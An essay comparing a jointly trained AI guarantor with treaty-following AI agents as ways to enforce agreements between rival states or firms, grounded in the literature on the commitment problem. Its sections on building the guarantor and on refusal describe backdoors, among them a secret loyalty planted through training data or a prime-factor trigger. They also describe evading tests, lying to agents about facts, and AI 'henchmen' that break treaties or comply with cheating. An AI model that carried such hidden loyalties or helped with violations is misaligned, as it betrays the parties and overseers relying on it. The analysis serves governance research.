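# Enforcing an agreement with one joint AI or with every party's own AI

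## Why would an agreement need AI systems to enforce it?

Governments and companies that compete over advanced artificial intelligence may have reason to make an agreement, such as one to train no system above a certain size or to share the income from AI. The agreement might have to last for decades, and each party to it (a state, a company or any other actor that it binds) has to believe that the others will keep it. Courts and police provide much of that assurance inside a country, but nobody provides it between great powers. Two proposals would give the job to AI systems. In one, the parties jointly train a single system and give it the power to enforce the terms. In the other, each party keeps its own AI systems, which refuse to help break the agreement.

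Both proposals are answers to a problem that students of war worked out decades ago, without AI in mind.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so both should be better off with a settlement that divides the stakes roughly as fighting would have. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom conclude that a contested territory or a lopsided balance of power cannot by itself explain a war. We also need to know why the two sides did not settle.

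The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main answers. One is private information: each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to misstate them. The other is the commitment problem. Two sides can find a deal that both prefer to fighting and still fail to make it, because one of them will later gain by breaking it and no authority stands above them to prevent that. (Fearon also considered disputes over things that the parties cannot divide, and found this explanation less compelling.)

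In an invented example, North and South dispute an income of 100 a year for ten years, 1,000 in all. If they fight, the winner takes all the income from the remaining years, and each side loses 10 to the fighting. In the first year each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth an average of 490 to each side. An even split is worth 500 to each, so both prefer it.

Now suppose that North's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent in the second year, when 900 of income is left. North could then expect 800 from fighting but only 450 from honouring the even split. Even if North gave South all of the first year's 100, South could expect only 80 more, because that is all its threat to fight would then be worth and North would have no reason to concede more. South can therefore expect about 180 from peace and 490 from fighting at once, so it fights at once. North would gladly have promised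 to keep to the even split, and would have done better than by fighting if South could have believed the promise.

If the odds had stayed even, North would have expected 440 from fighting in the second year and 450 from the split, so the deal would have held without an enforcer. The deal can fail because power shifts. But the shift would not harm South if North could bind itself in the first year to keep the deal. This is why Fearon traced preventive war to the lack of a binding commitment rather than to one side's growth in itself.

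Powell (2006) argued that a large and rapid shift in power is the common mechanism in three cases that Fearon had described: preventive war, a pre-emptive strike by a side that gains from moving first, and bargaining over things that themselves affect future bargaining power. Powell's example of the last is the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. Computing power looks like another example, because a party that negotiates a larger allowance of chips can use them to train a stronger system, then use that system to reopen the negotiation. A promise to use the chips only for peaceful purposes has the same problem as North's promise to South.

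### What advanced AI changes

If AI can move power between rivals quickly, the shift between North's first year and its second becomes larger and faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to the period before one state develops superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war and that commitment problems are the larger of its two sources. This argument depends on how fast a lead in AI turns into military or economic dominance, which nobody has measured. The commitment problem is serious if one violation could decide the contest, but if the conversion is slow, rivals can respond to each small violation as it comes and ordinary retaliation may be enough.

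Advanced AI also changes who carries out a leader's orders. So far, a ruler who decides to break a treaty has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to do it, and some of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. This has never been a dependable safeguard, but a foreign rival could give it some weight because a large secret violation needs many willing people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that people can today delegate tasks only to other humans, whose goals often differ from their own. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that, with AGI, artificial minds could do all the work an institution needs to survive. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would therefore no longer need the consent of the people who might have refused.

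*Law-Following AI 3*, an essay arguing for AI agents that obey the law, describes two leading AI firms, X and Y, considering a deal in which both would adopt common safety measures, so that neither has to race, and split the profits from AGI. X has to consider what Y's future AI agent will do if its objective is to maximise the value of Y's shares. The agent might create a subagent that quietly earns money and sends cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even after discovering the scheme. The agent might also corrupt the courts in which X would sue. A firm or a state acts only through its agents, so if Y cannot show that its agents will perform the contract, X has little reason to sign.

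Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why delegating to AI could one day be more dependable than delegating to people. Designers could build systems with fewer competing desires, test them in simulated high-stakes situations, and perhaps read their reasoning directly. Such systems could preserve a goal over very long periods, for example a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and they concede that humanity currently knows less about how to predict and control advanced AI than it does about humans. Any scheme in which AI systems enforce an agreement depends on progress on that problem.

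### Two arrangements, and two differences between them

A *joint guarantor* is one AI system that all the parties train or approve together and empower to enforce the agreement. It might watch data centres, collect payments, impose penalties or shut off a violator's computing power. No single party is its principal (the person or body whose instructions an AI system follows). In Fearon's terms, the parties would be building the authority they lack.

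Under *distributed refusal*, each party's own AI systems independently decline to help violate the agreement but otherwise go on serving that party. The best-developed version is treaty-following AI, an agent that obeys its principal except where obedience would breach a designated treaty. Such agents restore something like the check that reluctant soldiers provided, in a form that rivals might be able to inspect.

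People who compare the two tend to treat the choice as a single one, between a central enforcer and a decentralised check. It is really two choices. One concerns how many systems the agreement depends on. The other concerns what those systems do, since a system can act against a violator or it can merely withhold its help. Crossing them gives four possibilities:

| | Withholds help | Acts |
|---|---|---|
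| **One system that the parties share** | A joint system holds a key to every large data centre and declines to release it for a forbidden training run | Joint guarantor |
| **Each party's own systems** | Distributed refusal | Each party's systems pay what it owes, report its violations or penalise other violators |

The unnamed corners matter because arguments that seem to favour one arrangement often support only half of it. If several independent systems are safer than one, that is a reason to choose the lower row, but it doesn't settle whether those systems should act. If a mistaken refusal does less damage than a mistaken penalty, that is a reason to prefer the left column, which includes a single shared system that can only refuse.

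Actual proposals also stray across the lines. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests that X and Y agree on six terms:

- every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, benefits from or deploys will be law-following;
- a neutral third party, under a duty of confidentiality, may inspect those agents and their development;
- the firms will instruct the agents to assume that the agreement binds them;
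- the firms will generally cause all their agents to give the agreement full effect;
- in a legal dispute neither firm may use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology;
- any ambiguity counts in favour of more constraint on the agents and their principals.

This contract covers many AI systems, one set per firm, and mostly requires restraint from them. But giving it "full effect" can also require them to act. If the contract requires Y to hand over a share of its profits, an agent that gives it full effect makes the payment. The essay concludes that the contract would probably not be watertight, but would give each firm much better assurance than it has when agents are free to break the law.

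### Five parties and two terms

In a small example, parties A, B, C, D and E hold 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the world's AI capacity, meaning computing power and the systems that run on it. They agree to one prohibition and one positive duty. No party may train an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, and every party must pay a fixed share of its AI income into a common fund.

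The ceiling gives A and B the most to fear from each other. B knows that if A secretly trains a much stronger system, the 60 per cent that the others hold may matter little. C, D and E together hold only as much as B, and they also worry that A and B, which jointly hold 70 per cent, could decide to drop the agreement.

The fund creates a different temptation. If income is proportional to capacity and the fund pays out equally, A puts in 40 of every 100 and gets 20 back, B puts in 30 and gets 20, and each small party puts in 10 and gets 20. A might accept these terms today in return for the ceiling, but once it no longer needs the ceiling, it has a strong reason to stop paying.

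The two terms also require different things of an enforcer. A forbidden training run takes a lot of skilled work, and if A's AI systems do most of it, their refusal may stop the run or at least slow it greatly. Refusal cannot make A pay into the fund, however. A's systems can decline to hide income or to run a scheme like the one with the cheques, but if A's leaders never order the payment, the systems have nothing to refuse. A guarantor with access to A's accounts could collect what A owes, but it could also take money A does not owe, by mistake or because someone had tampered with it.

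### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed on another round in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet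 UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether that round took place or what came of it.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and to allow AI no autonomy in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government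 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

This is an example of Fearon's problem. Both leaders may sincerely prefer that humans on both sides make the large military decisions. But VOA quotes Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, as saying that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A side that lets its machines decide gains that speed, and neither side has a published way to find out whether the other has done so. Washington also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit.

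The other recent instrument is a domestic one, a White House accord that leading American AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place, and an independent board committee will aim to have met to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord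 on Thursday* (2026).

The reported terms of the US–China understandings and of the accord don't make any AI system an enforcer. The accord relies on employees, auditors and directors. Some less prominent contract may already use one of the two arrangements.

If the two governments took the Shenzhen understanding literally, it would constrain the choice between one joint AI and each party's own. A joint guarantor with authority to use force on its own judgement is an AI system with autonomy in major military actions, which Bessent says the two presidents rejected. That objection would not apply to a guarantor that could only freeze payments or cut off computing power, or to systems that merely refuse orders. However, an AI that refuses a human order is hard to reconcile with Bessent's wish to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. Trump has also declared his opposition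 to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and it would be hard to argue that a shared enforcer with power over American data centres is not such regulation.

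## How would a jointly trained guarantor work?

### Where the idea comes from

A joint guarantor with enough power would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world government, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as security.

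Bostrom thinks a good singleton would be valuable because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. His main worry is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, though not necessarily by conquest. Support for one could build slowly, or a catastrophe could create that support, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses unification by treaty.

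His definition of a singleton also covers the rival arrangement, in which each party uses its own AI. One of his examples is a moral code whose followers favour one another, so everyone else eventually finds it worthwhile to adopt it. If every party's AI systems followed the same treaty without exception, the world might have a singleton with no central machine.

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) described how rival AIs could create a central guarantor without first trusting each other. Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, or they can merge, which exposes them to managers who pursue their own ends. Dai thought AIs could merge without that second problem. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures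 of how much each AI values each outcome), then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would only have to check the new AI while they were building it, which Dai considered much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

AIs could also modify themselves to pursue a common goal, but then they might need a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai noticed that once only two blocs are left, there is no third party. Two great powers are in roughly this position, which is why building an AI jointly is attractive to them.

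Finnveden and colleagues make a similar proposal for humans. People or institutions that disagree about values, but are willing to compromise on goals that represent all their interests, might together design AI systems that embody the compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it, for example with military capabilities. Finnveden and colleagues call this speculative and offer it as a possible solution to Fearon's commitment problem. They don't explain how the parties would do it.

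A guarantor of this kind should have a different goal from Dai's third AI, which maximises a weighted average of the parties' interests and so would sometimes let a party break the agreement. Take the five parties from the earlier example, with 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the world's AI capacity. Suppose a forbidden training run would benefit A by 100 and harm B by 60 and C, D and E by 20 each, on some common scale. The losses come to 120, so the run does more harm than good. But a system that weights each party by its capacity counts A's gain as 40 and the others' losses as 24, and allows the run. With equal weights it would count 20 against 24 and stop it. A guarantor that simply enforces the ceiling would stop the run whatever the weights.

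AIs may also be unable to merge in Dai's way. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) objects that AI systems may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and compares AIs that read each other's code to people who try to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. The first objection matters little for a joint guarantor, since the parties would train a new system on agreed terms and would not have to merge anything. The second is more serious, because a trained system consists of a vast number of numerical settings and no party can find the clause about the ceiling among them. To check the system during construction, the parties therefore have to check the data, people and machines that produce it.

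### Building it

The parties would start by writing a specification, which has to contain the terms, the evidence that counts as proof of a violation, the measures the guarantor may take, and the people whose instructions it follows. A party can corrupt this step without breaking any rule, by securing wording that leaves it a loophole. If the ceiling applies to "a training run", A can train a system in five stages, each below the ceiling, and truthfully say that no run exceeded it. If "AI income" means income from sales, A can sell less AI and use more of it in its own factories.

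The negotiation might also fail because the parties committed themselves to demands beforehand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each commit a successor to demand 60 per cent of some contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit, and their demands will add up to 120 per cent. So parties that want a guarantor probably need an earlier, simpler agreement not to send agents already committed to a demand.

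The cheapest method would be to start from a model that one party has already trained, but that party would know the model's weaknesses better than anyone else. Training a new model from scratch would be fairer but more expensive. In either case, a party could slip in training examples that teach the guarantor to give that party the benefit of the doubt, or to behave differently when a rare phrase appears. The result would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one party against the system's stated rules. Each party could have a veto over the data, but a party that wants delay could then object to everything. Alternatively, each party could submit more material than the project needs, and the parties could draw lots to decide what is used. This would make it harder to plant one decisive example but would do little against a slant that runs through all of a party's material. Governments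 can also put pressure on their engineers through families and employers at home. If AI assistants do most of the engineering, they might shape the guarantor to suit themselves.

During training, each party would want its own observers to record which data went in and which code ran. But the computers have to stand somewhere, and the host controls the building and the electricity, and perhaps the supply of chips. It could run altered code while showing the observers the agreed version. It could also copy the system and change nothing. With a private copy, A can present it with one invented excuse after another until it finds one that the guarantor accepts, then use that excuse once, when it counts. (The host might also seize the finished system, which is a problem for any arrangement with a single home.)

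The parties could test the guarantor using the simulated high-stakes situations that Finnveden and colleagues recommend. They might run a thousand cases in which A exceeds the ceiling and check whether the guarantor ever ignores the violation, while supervisors monitor its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested.

But some inputs are easy to recognise and nearly impossible for testers to produce. The standard example is the pair of prime factors of a very large number, which anyone can check by multiplication but which may be beyond any computer to find. A party that chose the two primes could train the guarantor to obey whoever presents them, and simulation would not uncover this. Finnveden and colleagues propose placing a system under supervision whenever it receives such an unprecedented input, or using tools that reveal its intentions directly.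 Those tools would have to work on a system that one of the parties may have designed to defeat them, which makes inspecting the finished system one of the hardest parts of verification. The tests must also be kept secret, because a party that knows them can train the guarantor to pass.

The parties then have to hand over the powers, and none of them wants to go first. They could program the guarantor to carry out the agreement only after everyone has transferred what they promised. Until then, it would use each party's powers exactly as that party would have, so A would be no worse off if it transferred and B did not. This works well for money or digital permissions, which a system can hold and return, but less well for data centres, because A can hand over the keys to nine of them, keep copies, and hide a tenth. A gradual transfer would expose some of this cheating. For instance, the guarantor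 might spend two years only reading electricity meters before it gained any control over chips.

Finally, no party should expect one system to serve for fifty years. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution doesn't have to be perfectly stable from the start. Its founders could plan for a few decades and extend that as they learn more, and its AI systems could test their replacements. The difficulty is deciding who may order a replacement. If any party can, A can order one to suspend enforcement in the week before A breaks the ceiling. If all parties must agree and the guarantor has a fault in A's favour, A will veto the repair.

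A corrigible AI is one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) argues that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. Similarly, B has little reason to rely on a guarantor that A's president can switch off. The parties would have to control the off switch jointly, and someone other than the old guarantor should have final approval of its successor, since a biased guarantor may approve of the same bias.

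### Guarantors in civil wars

Nobody has built such a system, but warring groups have often asked an outsider to guarantee a peace. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter reports that between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. She argues that this is because two states can keep their armies after making peace, while the sides in a civil war have to merge theirs. As they do so, each side loses the means to enforce the deal and to survive an attack. Disarming slowly and in turns only postpones the moment when one of them is defenceless.

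Walter examined 41 civil wars. She counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. She defined a guarantee as a promise by an outside power to protect the adversaries while they carried out the treaty. A weak guarantee was only a public promise, a moderate one put at least 500 soldiers on the ground, and a strong one at least 10,000. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement. Two of the 35 wars without a guarantee also did, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter argues that both sets of rivals had no organised partisan armies to give up.

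Outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace is already likely, so Walter looked separately at the 17 wars in which the sides had negotiated. All six negotiations with guarantees succeeded, compared with two of the other eleven. Among these cases, high costs of war no longer predicted success, although a military stalemate still did. She also found that negotiations often stalled over guarantees. In 1979 Robert Mugabe's Patriotic Front signed the Lancaster House Agreement, which ended the war in Rhodesia, only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops.

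This weakens the objection but does not refute it. Six cases are few, and an outside power can still choose the most promising of several negotiations. To rule this out, we would need to know how guarantees come about, and Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had yet studied this systematically. Walter's claim about where the difficulty lies seems safer. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, 62 per cent of the negotiations covered, from 1940 to 1992, produced a signed bargain, but the sides never implemented almost half of those bargains.

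It is less clear how much force a guarantor needs. The 1997 article is about outsiders who enforce a treaty, whereas the book says that a third party may "enforce or verify" it. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary at all. Walter's own cases suggest that the amount of force needed depends on the treaty's other terms. Sudan's rebels had only a promise from the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie in 1972, but their treaty gave the South its own government and an equal share of the officers and soldiers in the southern command. The Lebanese agreement of 1958 provided little more than a coalition cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed it. In general, the more independent strength the treaty left to each side, the weaker the guarantee could be. If this carries over to AI, parties that keep substantial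 capacity of their own can rely on a weaker guarantor.

This might not carry over to AI agreements, partly because states that sign one keep their armies. They therefore start out more like the states in Walter's comparison, which reach settlements more often. They resemble disarmed rebels only to the extent that the agreement makes them give up something they would need if it failed. B is in that position if it stops at the ceiling while A secretly continues past it.

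Walter's guarantors also existed before the treaties did. She lists three conditions for a credible guarantee: the outsider has its own interest in keeping its promise, it has enough force to punish either side, and it can show its resolve, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would hit them. The interest can come from old colonial ties or investments. A joint guarantor has no such ties. Its behavior depends on its training, and all of its force comes from the parties it may have to restrain.

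The outside guarantors in Walter's cases could also leave. In Laos and Vietnam they withdrew after a settlement, and fighting soon resumed. An AI guarantor would not tire of the job or face an election. But rivals who would never accept a permanent outside guarantor may accept one for a transition. In Zimbabwe, Britain promised to keep its troops only until there was a new government.

### Four levels of power

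The parties could let the guarantor report violations, rule on disputes, control access to computing power, or use force. The table shows how each power would apply to the two duties in the example, the ceiling on training and the common fund. Suppose A pays the fund only 25 out of every 100, instead of the 40 it owes.

| Power | The ceiling | The fund |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tells the others that A has begun a forbidden run | Tells the others that A is 15 short |
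| Ruling on disputes | Decides whether five linked runs count as one | Decides whether A's internal use of AI counts as income |
| Controlling compute | Withholds an authorisation that A's chips need | Reduces A's allowance of computing power until it pays |
| Using force | Disables a data centre that runs without authorisation | Seizes A's assets |

Reporting is useful if the others can act on what they learn. An early warning about a forbidden run may give them time to catch up or impose sanctions, but a report about the fund could make matters worse. If the others respond by expelling A, the fund takes in 60 instead of 100 and pays the remaining four parties 15 each. B still puts in 30 but gets only 15 back, so it loses 15 instead of 10. If B leaves as well, C, D and E each get back exactly the 10 they put in, and the fund has no purpose. The fund only works if somebody can make A pay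 or persuade B to accept the larger loss.

A ruling gives the parties one answer to act on together. This may matter because Walter argues that vulnerable groups become hypersensitive to the smallest violation. If a faulty meter causes A to go slightly over the ceiling, a ruling that the meter was to blame could save the agreement. But if A did it deliberately, a ruling has no consequences for A unless the others act on it.

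Control over computing power suits the ceiling well. The guarantor only has to withhold an authorisation, and if it does so by mistake, A loses some time and can then resume the run. But this control is a poor way to collect money, because halving A's usable capacity also halves A's income and cuts its future payments from 40 to 20. A threat to do this might work, but carrying it out would hurt the parties that depend on the fund. A narrow power to debit A's accounts would be better and requires no control over chips. So the parties need not adopt the four levels in order, with each level including all the powers of the one before.

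Of the guarantor's powers, only force could be used against a hidden data centre that A may run on chips that need nobody's authorisation. If we assume, crudely, that strength is proportional to AI capacity and that each party gives the guarantor the same fraction *s* of its own capacity, the guarantor has 100*s* and A keeps 40(1 − *s*). The guarantor is then stronger than A if *s* exceeds 40/140, or about 29 per cent, stronger than A and B together if *s* exceeds 70/170, or about 41 per cent, and stronger than all five parties combined if *s* exceeds 50 per cent.

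At that point the guarantor could probably meet both of Bostrom's conditions for a singleton, and the parties could no longer replace it if it resisted. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-based institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. Few agreements justify creating an institution that lasting. If the other parties helped against A, a much smaller guarantor might be enough. For the two duties in the example, the guarantor plausibly wouldn't need to be armed if it can report, issue rulings, stop training runs and debit accounts, and if the parties keep enough strength themselves to deal with a hidden data centre.

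### Neutral between whom?

The main attraction of a joint guarantor is that it belongs to no party. Testers can check part of this claim by swapping the parties' names in a thousand simulated disputes and seeing whether the rulings change. They should also swap the parties' circumstances, because a slanted system might pass the first test by favouring whichever party has the most data centres, without ever using A's name. If C gets the same treatment as A when it has A's data centres and excuses, the guarantor is impartial between the parties.

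A jointly trained guarantor may still favour the parties that wrote the terms. Suppose A trained a system five times larger than the ceiling before it signed, and the agreement lets every party keep the systems it already has. This exemption applies to all five parties, but only A has a system to exempt. An impartial guarantor would protect A's advantage for as long as the agreement lasted, and it would pass every swap test, since C would get the same exemption if it had such a system. The terms can also be biased against A, which could complain that the fund pays five equal shares even if most of the people covered by the agreement live under A.

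The Lancaster House Agreement had a term of this kind. It guaranteed white Rhodesians 20 per cent of the seats in the lower house of parliament, although, as Walter notes, 97 per cent of the population was Black. Even if Britain had been a flawless guarantor and had treated every violation by either side alike, it would still have been upholding a parliament in which a small minority had far more seats than its numbers would have earned. Perhaps ending the war justified that concession, but the negotiators chose it, and the guarantor's fairness had no bearing on whether they conceded too much.

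One remedy is to write the terms early. Bostrom argues that a singleton created before anyone has a decisive technological advantage could distribute the benefits more equitably than one that arises from such an advantage. This is less reassuring for C, which enters the negotiations with only a quarter of A's capacity.

A jointly trained guarantor does not help a country that never signed the agreement. For the ceiling to protect the five parties, the guarantor must also stop a sixth country from training a larger system. That country neither agreed to the ceiling nor helped choose the data, so it would see the guarantor as the combined power of the other five.

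## How would refusal by each party's own AI work?

Under distributed refusal, the parties build nothing together and hand over none of their capacity. A keeps its 40 per cent, and its AI agents keep working in its ministries, laboratories and factories. But when A's leaders order a training run above the agreed ceiling, the agents refuse to work on it. B would therefore have to trust its rival's own workforce to uphold the agreement, which is an unusual arrangement.

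### From domestic law to a treaty

The idea began as a proposal about domestic law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. They mean agents that can do anything at a computer that a human expert can. They call an agent without this legal limit an "AI henchman", and worry that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The second refusal matters because a minister who only says "win this contract" may never learn that the agent paid a bribe.

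The law mostly relies on punishing people afterwards, which works badly on governments. Officials may have immunity or hope for a pardon, and an AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than forty scholars met in Cambridge and disagreed about whether lawsuits and insurance would make private companies' agents obey the law. But few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

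Earlier legal scholars tended to assume that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Today's models can read the rule itself, and a model that can read a statute can also read a treaty. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore propose agents that put a designated treaty, instead of domestic law, above their principals' orders. States remain the only parties to the treaty, and the agent needs no legal personality. It treats the text as a fixed limit on the goals it may accept and the means it may use. It is not supposed to decide by weighing penalties, because an agent that obeyed the ceiling only to spare A from sanctions would break it whenever it expected A to escape them.

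A law-following agent would not always refuse a run that the treaty forbids. In many states a treaty has no domestic effect until the legislature enacts it. If A's legislature never enacts the ceiling, or later repeals it, the run is legal in A and a law-following agent may help with it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could refer directly to the treaty text even in such states. They add that two governments could publish a nonbinding political statement and still have their agents treat it as binding law. But the agents would need a written text to check. They could not check the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, because no written statement from the talks contains it.

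A government that intends to keep the treaty has its own reason to want agents that refuse to break it, because it would struggle to prove its intent while its agents remained free to cheat on its behalf. A's henchman might break the treaty without an order because it judges that A would benefit. B cannot easily tell this from a violation that A's leaders ordered and can now deny, so B may assume they ordered it.

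### From an order to a refusal

*Treaty-Following AI* describes one way to implement the check in a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it acts. Suppose A's leaders ask an agent to prepare a training run at 95 per cent of the ceiling. The agent would go through roughly these steps:

- It looks for treaty terms that the goal, or its own plan for reaching the goal, might breach. Here it finds the ceiling.
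- It considers the plausible readings of that term. Perhaps the trial runs that precede the main run count towards the total, which would bring it to 104 per cent.
- If the text leaves the question open, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as the rulings of an arbitral body, and ranks the readings.
- It estimates the probability that the run would be a breach and compares this with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty itself may define.
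- It refuses if the probability is too high, and may suggest a smaller run instead.

If the agent thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that trial runs count, it refuses under a limit of 10 per cent and goes ahead under a limit of 20 per cent. A low limit seems right for the ceiling, since a mistaken refusal just delays A. In other areas, a mistaken refusal could be disastrous. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers who depend on it.

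The same report notes that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Governments may feel the same way. If they know their agents will apply every clause without the tolerance officials used to show, they may agree to fewer clauses.

A full legal analysis before every action would also take a lot of time and computation. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on a quick sense of when a legal problem is likely, as law-abiding people do, and do the full analysis only in those cases. The agents could also look up how others had reasoned about similar orders.

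I would expect more trouble from the facts than from the law.

An agent judges the situation that its principal describes, and A's leaders can falsely tell it that the other parties have waived the ceiling or that the run is only a simulation. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a sycophantic agent, which leans towards what its user wants to hear, may accept very unlikely facts if they make the order lawful. Under distributed refusal, A can also rehearse its excuses on the copies it owns, whereas with a joint guarantor it would first have to obtain a private copy. The treaty could reduce this problem by telling agents to disbelieve any claim of a waiver that lacks the other parties' digital signatures, but it could not provide a similar check for every lie.

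### The need for many hands

Refusal by AI agents copies an older check on power, which is that people can refuse to help someone seize it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders might make an AI workforce openly loyal to themselves, or someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people use. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies that include rules requiring AI systems to refuse to assist a coup.

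Anthropic adopted this reasoning in its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' and users' instructions, and on a duty to comply with applicable law.

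Neither document would reliably protect the ceiling. If A's elected government orders a training run that A's own laws permit, it is not obviously seizing power illegitimately or breaking domestic law, so a model could follow either document and still help with the run. To prevent this, the parties would have to add the treaty to whichever document they use.

Human reluctance also probably never protected treaties as well as it protected against coups. *Treaty-Following AI* claims that treaties often forbid things that a large fraction of a state's people would rather not do. This is plausible for a massacre but less so for an arms limit, which many people may be willing to break for their country. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to grasp its scale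 only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An agent whose training made it put the treaty first could be a better safeguard than those employees were.

Without such training, an AI would probably be less likely than a human to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that an AI henchman has no moral objections, no career to lose and little reason to talk to the press. They also cite experiments on delegating tasks, in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did.

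### Which agents the treaty has to cover

A refusal by one agent is worthless if A can give the same order to another. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider three options for which agents to cover: those a state deploys in particular domains, all those it deploys, or all those operating from its territory under its law. They focus on the first, which is the narrowest, but recognise that a state could evade it by using another department's agents.

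Even a treaty that covers all of a government's agents may do little to enforce the ceiling. Suppose A's government uses 5 of A's 40 percentage points of capacity and companies use the other 35. The treaty would leave out the companies' 35 points, which is more than B has in total. A's leaders could ask a friendly company to do the training, or the company could do it unasked.

Companies cannot sign treaties, so the states would have to bind them indirectly. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that each state could promise to pass a law requiring private agents to follow the treaty, or accept responsibility for any violation by an agent operating from its territory. A state could also deploy separate treaty-following agents to police the private ones, although policing is a much more active job than refusing. Companies could make a similar agreement among themselves. The contract between X and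 Y in *Law-Following AI 3* avoids some of the gaps because it also covers agents from which a firm merely benefits. A treaty with the same wording would cover an agent that a sixth country runs on A's behalf.

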